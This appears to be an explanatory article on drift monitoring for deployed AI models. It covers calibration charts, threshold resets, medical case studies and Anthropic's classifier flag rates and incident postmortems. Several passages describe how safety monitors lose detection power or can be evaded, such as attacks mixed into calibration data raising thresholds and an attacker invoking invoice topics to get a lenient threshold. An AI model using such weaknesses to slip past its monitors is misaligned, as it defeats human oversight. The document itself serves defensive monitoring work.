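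The confidence intervals for the four policies also overlap, and they are hard to interpret because Rahman and Tabassum resampled whole years, which scrambles the order that volatility depends on. As a result, the measured volatility of the policy of no updates, 0.032, falls just below its own interval of 0.033 to 0.078. At a bank, the reliability signals would also arrive late, because a loan can take years to default.

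### A chart for the model's stated probabilities

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) describes a more sensitive signal of lost reliability, a version of the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart that quality engineers use to detect small but persistent changes. The chart needs a predicted probability for each event and, later, a record of whether the event happened.

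Suppose a system estimates the probability p that each of an assistant's replies is wrong, and the operator wants to know if the odds of an error have grown by a factor δ. Each graded reply contributes

W = log[δ/(δp + 1 − p)] if the reply is wrong

W = log[1/(δp + 1 − p)] if it is right

and the chart keeps a running total that cannot go below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

With p = 0.1 and δ = 2, a wrong reply adds 0.60 to the total and a right one subtracts 0.10. If 10% of replies are wrong, as predicted, the average change is −0.026 per reply and the total stays near zero. If the odds of a wrong reply double, 18% of replies are wrong and the total rises by an average of 0.031 per reply.

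Franck and colleagues set the chart's alarm limit by simulating thousands of outcomes that match the predictions and seeing how high the total goes by chance. They aimed for an average of one false alarm every 200 steps and got one every 205 to 234. When the odds of the event doubled, the chart raised an alarm after an average of 37 predictions.

They also tested the chart on a classifier that distinguishes vehicles from animals in photographs. They left birds and planes out of its training and calibration data. The first 3,500 photographs contained neither, and the chart raised no alarm. From photograph 3,501 on, half were of birds or planes, and the chart raised an alarm at photograph 3,533. New kinds of objects that appeared less often would take longer to detect, as Franck and colleagues acknowledge. The direction of the expected change matters too, since only two of the four versions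 of the chart they tried detected this change.

Franck and colleagues advise operators to find the cause of an alarm before correcting the probabilities again. In their example, new probabilities might match the classifier's average accuracy on the new mix of photographs, but the classifier would still be no better at recognising a plane.

### Choosing the data for a new band

A reset also requires choosing how much recent data to use. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of patients hospitalized with COVID-19, describes the trade-off. A short window follows changes quickly but may contain too few patients, while a long one may include outdated cases. The researchers chose the latest 2,000 patients.

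An adaptive window changes its length according to the data. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) presents a clinical system with such a window, which Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) review in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*. The system updates a curve of predicted against actual risk as outcomes arrive. When the error grows, it raises an alarm and identifies a stretch of recent data for recalibration. In simulations, most of the data in these stretches came from after the drift began.

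The error-based detector ADWIN can estimate where a change began. *One or two things we know about concept drift* explains that ADWIN tries every point that could divide the stored results into old and new. It compares the averages on either side, adjusted for sampling noise, and places the change where they differ most. Suppose an assistant's error rate is 6% over 700 graded answers and 15% over the next 300. Dividing the results after answer 700 gives a gap of 9 percentage points. Dividing them after answer 500 gives a gap of only 5.4, because the later group then mixes old and new results. ADWIN therefore places the change after answer 700, and the last 300 answers become the new sample.

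Recalibrating after a change removes outdated traffic from the calibration set. But if the change was a failure, the new set consists almost entirely of data from the failure.

### Limits that never fire

A trigger is useful only if its limit suits the statistic it monitors. Miao, Yang and Cai (2026), in *AdaptLSTM*, are unusually open about getting this wrong. Their system forecasts the load on Alibaba's servers and updates the forecasting model when its recent average error exceeds a reference value. They report four mistakes from early versions:

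- They took the reference from training data, which included idle periods that inflated the error. The limit was too high for the detector to trigger.
- They averaged the reference errors differently from the live errors, so the two had different distributions.
- They added one standard deviation, about 0.03, to the reference as a margin. Real drift typically raised the error by only 0.005, and the detector triggered no updates in any of four test scenarios.
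- They required a 30% rise in error, which drift rarely caused.

The third mistake resembles the sample-size mismatch in the earlier simulations. The standard deviation of 0.03 describes single errors, but the detector averages up to 20. If the errors are independent, an average of 20 has a standard deviation of only 0.0067, so the margin was more than four times too wide. Even with the right margin, a rise of 0.005 would be hard to distinguish from noise. The detector would have to average about 320 errors for that rise to equal three standard deviations.

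Miao and colleagues instead removed the margin, so the detector triggers whenever the recent average is above the reference. In stable conditions, that should happen about half the time. On one real server dataset without artificial drift, the detector triggered 35 updates in 301 steps, although the model's error without updates was less than 1% above the reference. Such triggers do little harm when each causes one small update to a forecasting model, but they would be a serious nuisance if each one reset a monitor or called an engineer.

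On a second set of real data, the detector triggered no updates, which Miao and colleagues interpret as proper restraint in stable conditions. But the error without updates was 0.0312, compared with 0.0139 for a model updated at every step. The detector checks only whether errors have risen above the reference, so if the model was already performing poorly when the researchers measured the reference, equally poor performance later would not trigger an update.

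The trigger's advantage over a schedule also depended on the data. On the first set, with artificial drift added, updating every eight steps gave a lower error than the trigger in three of four scenarios, with a similar number of updates. On the second set, where the drift was more severe, the trigger did better in all four. In another comparison in the same paper, the trigger also did better than a matched schedule.

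### How a new band can hide a failure

Suppose an assistant answers questions using documents that a search system adds to each prompt. The search system breaks and starts returning empty pages. The activations change, and the monitor correctly raises an alarm. If the operator resets the band using the following week's traffic, prompts with empty pages will count as normal and the alarms will stop, even though the assistant is still answering without its documents. The monitor may then raise an alarm when engineers repair the search system.

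Some detectors make this replacement automatically. According to *Driftage*, ADWIN discards the older part of its window after an alarm and uses the newer part for comparison. It can then look for the next change, but it no longer has a record of performance before the last one.

Frequent resets can also hide a gradual failure. Suppose an assistant's error rate rises by one percentage point a month from 6.5%, and the operator's rule is to investigate if the rate exceeds the previous month's by more than three points. After a year, the error rate is 18.5% and the rule has never triggered an investigation. A comparison with the original rate would have triggered one in the fourth month.

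### Safeguards

A fixed set of test questions with known answers can show that a model has changed even if its users have not. Guan and colleagues describe a study that gave GPT-4 questions from a radiology training examination and repeated them several months later. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of the new answers may have been better, so the operator also needs to grade them. A fixed set lacks new topics, and its known answers can become outdated, as with the shortened refund period, so the operator still has to grade fresh answers.

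Keeping the original band lets an operator see how far several small resets have moved the monitor. One of Miao and colleagues' examples shows why a fixed reference is useful. After a sudden shift, the forecasting error rose from about 0.164 to 0.21, and the first update lowered it to about 0.173. Because the reference was still 0.164, the detector triggered three more updates, and the error fell to about 0.165. If the first alarm had moved the reference to 0.21, an error of 0.173 would have looked like good performance, though Miao and colleagues did not test that alternative. However, a retained band continues to raise alarms after a benign shift. An operator could instead keep it only as a record and require a person to approve any reset that moves the new band too far from it.

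Reviewers should check the data for a new band to include new kinds of harmless input and remove bad inputs. *Physically Consistent Risk Calibration for Open-World Alarm Filtering* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied fibre-optic cables that detect intruders from vibrations. In a simulation, a classifier with 99.9% accuracy on familiar events raised false alarms on 42% to 64% of unfamiliar harmless ones. Setting a threshold only on familiar harmless events did not solve the problem. Hou and colleagues added a filter for physically implausible signals, but in real recordings, new harmless events such as watering and passing vehicles still got through. They had to recalibrate on verified examples to control those false alarms.

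Verifying that the calibration examples are harmless matters because attacks among them raise the threshold. In the earlier invented example, recalibrating on harmless prompts alone set the threshold at 61.2. If the operator instead sets it to flag 5% of unreviewed traffic, and attacks make up 5% of that traffic, the threshold rises to 63.3 and detection falls from 77% to 63%. Hou and colleagues also recommend keeping some verified examples out of the calibration set to check the false-alarm rate. With too few calibration examples, the detector should raise no automatic alarms, but their released code used the highest available score as the threshold. They say this shortcut voids the guarantee.

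Even a reset on clean data needs a detection check, because restoring the false-positive rate can greatly reduce a monitor's ability to catch attacks, as it did in Tehabsim and colleagues' experiments. An operator can apply the old and new thresholds to the same 200 stored attacks and count how many the new one misses. The count is a poor guide to how well the monitor catches new kinds of attack, so the operator also needs to add to the stored set from time to time.

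### An illustrative alarm, from detection to decision

In this invented example, a company's support assistant has a monitor whose scores for harmless prompts have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Its threshold of 61.6 flags 1% of harmless prompts and catches 75% of attacks. One Monday, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap between recent scores and those in the calibration set reaches 0.067, above the operator's limit of 0.05. The monitor now flags 4.4% of harmless prompts.

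The operator first runs 500 fixed test questions. The assistant makes as many errors on them as before, so a change to the model is unlikely. The operator then uses an adaptive window to date the start of the drift to the previous Thursday, when a new customer's staff began asking about tax invoices. The invoice questions make up 10% of traffic, and the monitor flags 35% of them.

Graders then mark 500 random answers and find 40 errors, or 8%. The 95% interval runs from 5.9% to 10.7%, below the tolerated 11.5%, so the reliability rule would allow a reset. But the graders also mark 200 answers about invoices and find 44 errors, or 22%. A reset would make the monitor less likely to flag questions that the assistant often gets wrong. The operator keeps the band and sends invoice questions to human staff while a team corrects the assistant's reference material. In a new sample of 200 invoice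 answers, 14 are wrong, or 7%.

The operator now tries resetting the threshold using reviewed prompts. To flag only 1% of harmless prompts in the new mix, the threshold has to rise to 66.2. On 200 stored attacks, the old threshold caught 150 and the new one catches 81. That is below the operator's minimum of 130, so the operator restores the old threshold and refers the case to a person.

That person sets a separate threshold for invoice questions and keeps 61.6 for everything else. The monitor can then flag 1% of harmless prompts in each group without losing detection on the other 90% of traffic. But an attacker could mention an invoice to get the more lenient threshold, so staff also review a random sample of invoice conversations each week.

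## Observations from systems in use

Researchers need records of both a monitor's alarms and the model's errors over the same period to measure how often a drift alarm means the model is failing. Hospitals can often supply both, because they eventually learn which patients were ill and which died. The best real data therefore come from medicine, although the main studies replay stored records through a model instead of monitoring one in clinical use.

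### Chest X-rays at the start of COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, hospitals began to X-ray many patients with COVID-19 and fewer with other complaints. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested whether drift detectors would detect this change. They used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 patients, taken at a Canadian hospital system between 2016 and 2020, and a neural network they had fine-tuned to recognise 14 findings, such as pneumonia.

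The detector represented each image with 512 numbers from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images, together with the classifier's 14 outputs. It used maximum mean discrepancy to compare 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier one, leaving 30 days between the periods. It detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, stayed roughly level throughout, so by that measure the alarms were for benign shifts.

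The AUROC is computed from labels, so it checks the classifier independently of the drift statistic. However, the labels came from a program that reads radiologists' reports, and a new disease might change how radiologists write. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC could not measure the network's performance on the disease itself. The AUROC also measures only ranking. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which seven models for predicting kidney injury ranked patients about equally well for nine years while their predicted probabilities became less accurate.

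Kore and colleagues instead see the steady AUROC as a weakness of tracking performance alone. They argue that hospitals should also monitor inputs, partly because a labelled sample can go out of date. Suppose a hospital checks the alerts for 90 men and 10 women each month, matching its patient mix, and finds 7 false alerts among the men and 2 among the women, or 9% overall. If its patients become 90% women and the sample stays the same, the hospital will still measure 9%, although the true rate has risen to about 19%. With a drift alarm, the hospital would know to draw a new sample.

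The reference period in this experiment moved forward with the calendar, which in effect recalibrated the detector automatically. About 90 days after a lasting change, both sets of images come from after the change, so the detector no longer finds a difference between them, even if the classifier is still failing.

Simulated changes in the mix of patients showed that an alarm is a poor guide to the size of a shift. With 4,000 images on each side of the comparison, an extra 5% of patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for an alarm, but it took an extra 30% of patients over 65. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. With 500 images, none of the increases they tried in the share of men brought the p-value below 0.1. The same sample size had been enough to detect the shift during COVID-19, which suggests that the pandemic changed the images far more than an ordinary change in patients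 would. A small hospital might need months to collect 4,000 new X-rays.

### Predicting deaths at seven hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020, and trained a network to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. To detect shifts, they applied maximum mean discrepancy to the network's outputs. They measured performance against recorded deaths, which are independent of the detector and more reliable than labels that a program extracts from reports.

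The detector found no shift between men and women. It did find one between older and younger patients, and another when the model moved from community hospitals to academic ones, but not when it moved the other way. It also detected changes in how often doctors at one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. It did not detect a switch to a more sensitive troponin test at two other hospitals. It found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, but a rolling 14-day window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

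Subasri and colleagues report that the shifts they identified lowered the AUROC, the AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) or both. The AUPRC summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged patients who die. The table shows some of the changes.

| Shift | Patients | Change in AUROC | Change in AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community to academic hospitals | 65 and over | −0.05 | −0.02 |
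| Community to academic hospitals | Younger | +0.07 | −0.26 |
| BNP testing | Diseases of the nervous system | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| D-dimer testing | Digestive diseases | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| D-dimer testing | Circulatory diseases | −0.09 | −0.22 |

For younger patients, only one of the two measures indicates that the shift did harm. The AUPRC falls when deaths become rarer, even if the model ranks patients as well as before, so a lower death rate among younger patients at academic hospitals could explain the second row. The study's margins of error come from training the network five times with different starting weights. They don't include chance variation in which patients were admitted, which could be large for a single group of diagnoses.

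These results show that a drift detector can find harmful shifts in real hospital data. They don't show what share of alarms would indicate harmful shifts in ordinary use, because the researchers chose comparisons where they thought a shift might cause harm. A monitor running every day would also encounter many changes that nobody would think to study.

Subasri and colleagues replayed the period from March 2019 to August 2020 and retrained the model whenever the detector raised an alarm. They report that this increased the AUROC by 0.44 over a model left unchanged during the pandemic. Because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Yet their base model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the groups of diagnoses they describe, using test data from 2019 and 2020. The 0.44 figure may refer to a few bad weeks or may be a mistake,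 and it is weak support for retraining on drift alarms until someone explains it.

Accounts of live medical systems are mostly anecdotes. A review of AI for diagnosing lung sounds, *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, mentions a widely used sepsis alarm that operators had to switch off during the pandemic because the patients had changed, but gives no error rates.

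### Changes that the model ignores

A later X-ray experiment shows one way a monitor can raise a false alarm. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, used two public classifiers that turn each image into 1,024 numbers and compute their outputs from those numbers in a final layer. Suppose a final layer computed 2a + b from two numbers a and b. Adding 1 to a and subtracting 2 from b would change both numbers but not the output. With 1,024 numbers and only a few outputs, many such changes are possible.

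Badea and colleagues made three of them, of different sizes, in each classifier. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor of the logits never did. The researchers also distorted the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit monitor in 52%.

Monitoring the outputs is not always better, though. The size of the internal shift was the best predictor of losses in AUROC, although it did not help predict how much the accuracy of the probabilities would suffer. Both classifiers fell short of the quality standard that the researchers had set in advance, so the percentages may not carry over to better classifiers.

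This experiment would probably fail if repeated exactly on the last layer of a language model. That layer turns a few thousand numbers into logits for tens of thousands of tokens, so it may not ignore any direction completely. Some directions could still have very little effect on the answer, and a monitor based on the Mahalanobis distance would be as sensitive to those as to the ones that matter.

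### Flag rates on production traffic

The most specific public figures for deployed language models come from Anthropic's classifiers for blocking dangerous requests. These classifiers detect harmful content, not drift, but their thresholds can go out of date in the same way. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, the two systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%.

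The thresholds were therefore stricter on WildChat than on the traffic they were meant for, perhaps because WildChat contains more suspicious requests. Tehabsim and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their thresholds came from curated instructions and flagged too many real prompts.

In Anthropic's newest system, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on production traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system makes decisions without acting on them. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the classifier and 500 would be refused. If harmless traffic drifted towards the probe's threshold,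 the operator would first notice a larger computing bill, because the classifier could still clear most of the extra exchanges.

A flag rate is not a false-positive rate, because some of the flagged exchanges deserve it. With h for the harmful share of traffic,

flag rate = (1 − h) · false-positive rate + h · detection rate

If 0.02% of exchanges are harmful and the system catches three-quarters of them, those catches account for 0.015 percentage points of the 0.05% flag rate, and the false-positive rate is about 0.035%. Without knowing what share of exchanges is harmful, a reader can conclude only that the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. A flag rate can also stay the same while false positives double and the system catches far fewer harmful exchanges.

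The new figure is less than a seventh of the 0.38% reported in the earlier paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Part of that improvement is probably real, but its size can't be determined from these two numbers. The old figure is the increase in refusals among 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 conversations, so chance alone could put the true value anywhere from 0.2% to 0.6%. It also counts conversations, while the new one counts queries, and a long conversation has more chances of a refusal.

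The new rate is a one-month average for one model, without the weekly figures needed to see whether a threshold had become outdated. Cunningham and colleagues did not measure the quality of Claude's ordinary answers that month, and Google's results for its Gemini probes come from test prompts, so neither can show whether answers were worse when there were more flags.

### Worse answers to the same questions

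The converse case, in which a model gets worse although its users have not changed, is better documented. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. From 5 August 2025, a routing error sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long prompts. A routine change on 29 August made the error more common, and it affected 16% of these requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. A second fault sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in the step that picks the next token, could drop the most probable one.

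A monitor of users' prompts could not have detected any of these faults. An activation monitor might have detected the misrouted requests if the other servers produced different activations. It would have been little use against the third fault, which occurred after the model had computed its probabilities, so the activations for the prompt would have looked normal.

The small share of affected requests would have been another obstacle. If 0.8% of scores change, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap cannot exceed 0.008, however extreme the new scores are. With 1,000 requests on each side, the test needs a gap of about 0.06. At 16%, the gap could reach 0.16, which the test could have detected easily. Some people were affected much more than the average suggests, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool,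 in that period had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic learned of the problem mainly from user complaints, which at first looked like normal variation. Its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company opened an investigation in late August and deployed the fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. The postmortem gives the share of requests affected but no error rate for them, so it is unknown how much worse the answers were, and users' reports are the only independent evidence of their quality.

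A similar report from April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A bug then deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn in some sessions, and a new instruction told the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm from that instruction, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, the instruction lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%.

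Losses of that size are hard to detect. If the score was a success rate that fell from 80% to 77%, a test would need about 2,900 independent tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number needed.

An activation monitor would have been more likely to detect the changes here than in 2025, because the new instruction was in every prompt and reasoning had been deleted from later ones. But the operator already knew about the new instruction, and an alarm would not have shown that the instruction made the model worse at programming.

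### What engineers do with frequent alarms

Even a correct alarm is useful only if someone investigates it. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with 18 engineers who run machine-learning systems. When discussing data errors, they most often complained about alerts that fire while the model is performing adequately. Many had put a separate alert on every input and output column, which makes at least one false alarm very likely. One engineer said that people were "getting bombed". Another estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action and reported ignoring most of them.

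Some teams silenced alerts, which can hide a real drop in performance. One engineer's company had built another model to reduce the noise. From its output, the engineer on duty might learn that an alert had fired 1,000 times and that staff had ignored it 45% of the time. If staff ignored alarms at that rate regardless of cause, they would investigate only 41% of harmful shifts when using a monitor that detects 75% of them.

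The engineers did not claim to know how to set better alert thresholds, and one said that choosing them was hard because nobody knew what they should be. The correct answers needed to measure performance could arrive two weeks late or never, so engineers who judged performance adequate when an alert fired must often have been relying on an impression. The interviews are good evidence that engineers distrust drift alarms, but weaker evidence that the alarms were wrong.

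Slow drift worried the engineers less than broken data did, because they retrained their models often. In a later account of the interviews, *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar and Garcia (2024) reported retraining schedules that ranged from hourly to every few months. Nobody described a scientific procedure for choosing a schedule, and one engineer called the choice "finger to the wind". Most companies could not retrain a large language model every day to keep up with drift, but they could recalibrate its monitor that often.

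One organisation paid freelancers to label about 20 examples a day by hand. One day's labels are too few for a useful estimate of an error rate, but a month's 600 would measure a rate of 6.5% to within about two percentage points. Many operators of language models could afford this, and they could then compare their alarms with the measured error rate.

### The missing records

There appears to be no public record comparing a deployed language model's drift alarms with separate measurements of the quality of its answers. The medical studies come closest, but they used small specialised networks and replayed data. Anthropic has published flag rates without data on answer quality, and accounts of bad answers without a record of drift alarms.

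Selective publication probably distorts the picture further. Both of Anthropic's reports concern faults that users had complained about. Published incidents make monitoring look worse than it is, because a fault that a monitor catches within an hour needs no public explanation. They also make the models look better than they are, since faults that nobody notices go unreported. Anthropic writes that it does not usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure, so a company that publishes nothing may have had as many faults.

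Published flag rates have a different bias, because a developer is most likely to publish one when presenting an improved system and has little reason to report a month when the rate tripled. Nothing suggests that Anthropic left out a worse month, but outsiders cannot check this.

Benign alarms are the least likely to become public. Suppose two companies each publish two postmortems in a year. One company's monitor raised four drift alarms, two of which correctly identified the faults. The other's raised 200, none of them related to either fault. Outsiders would see no difference between the two monitors.
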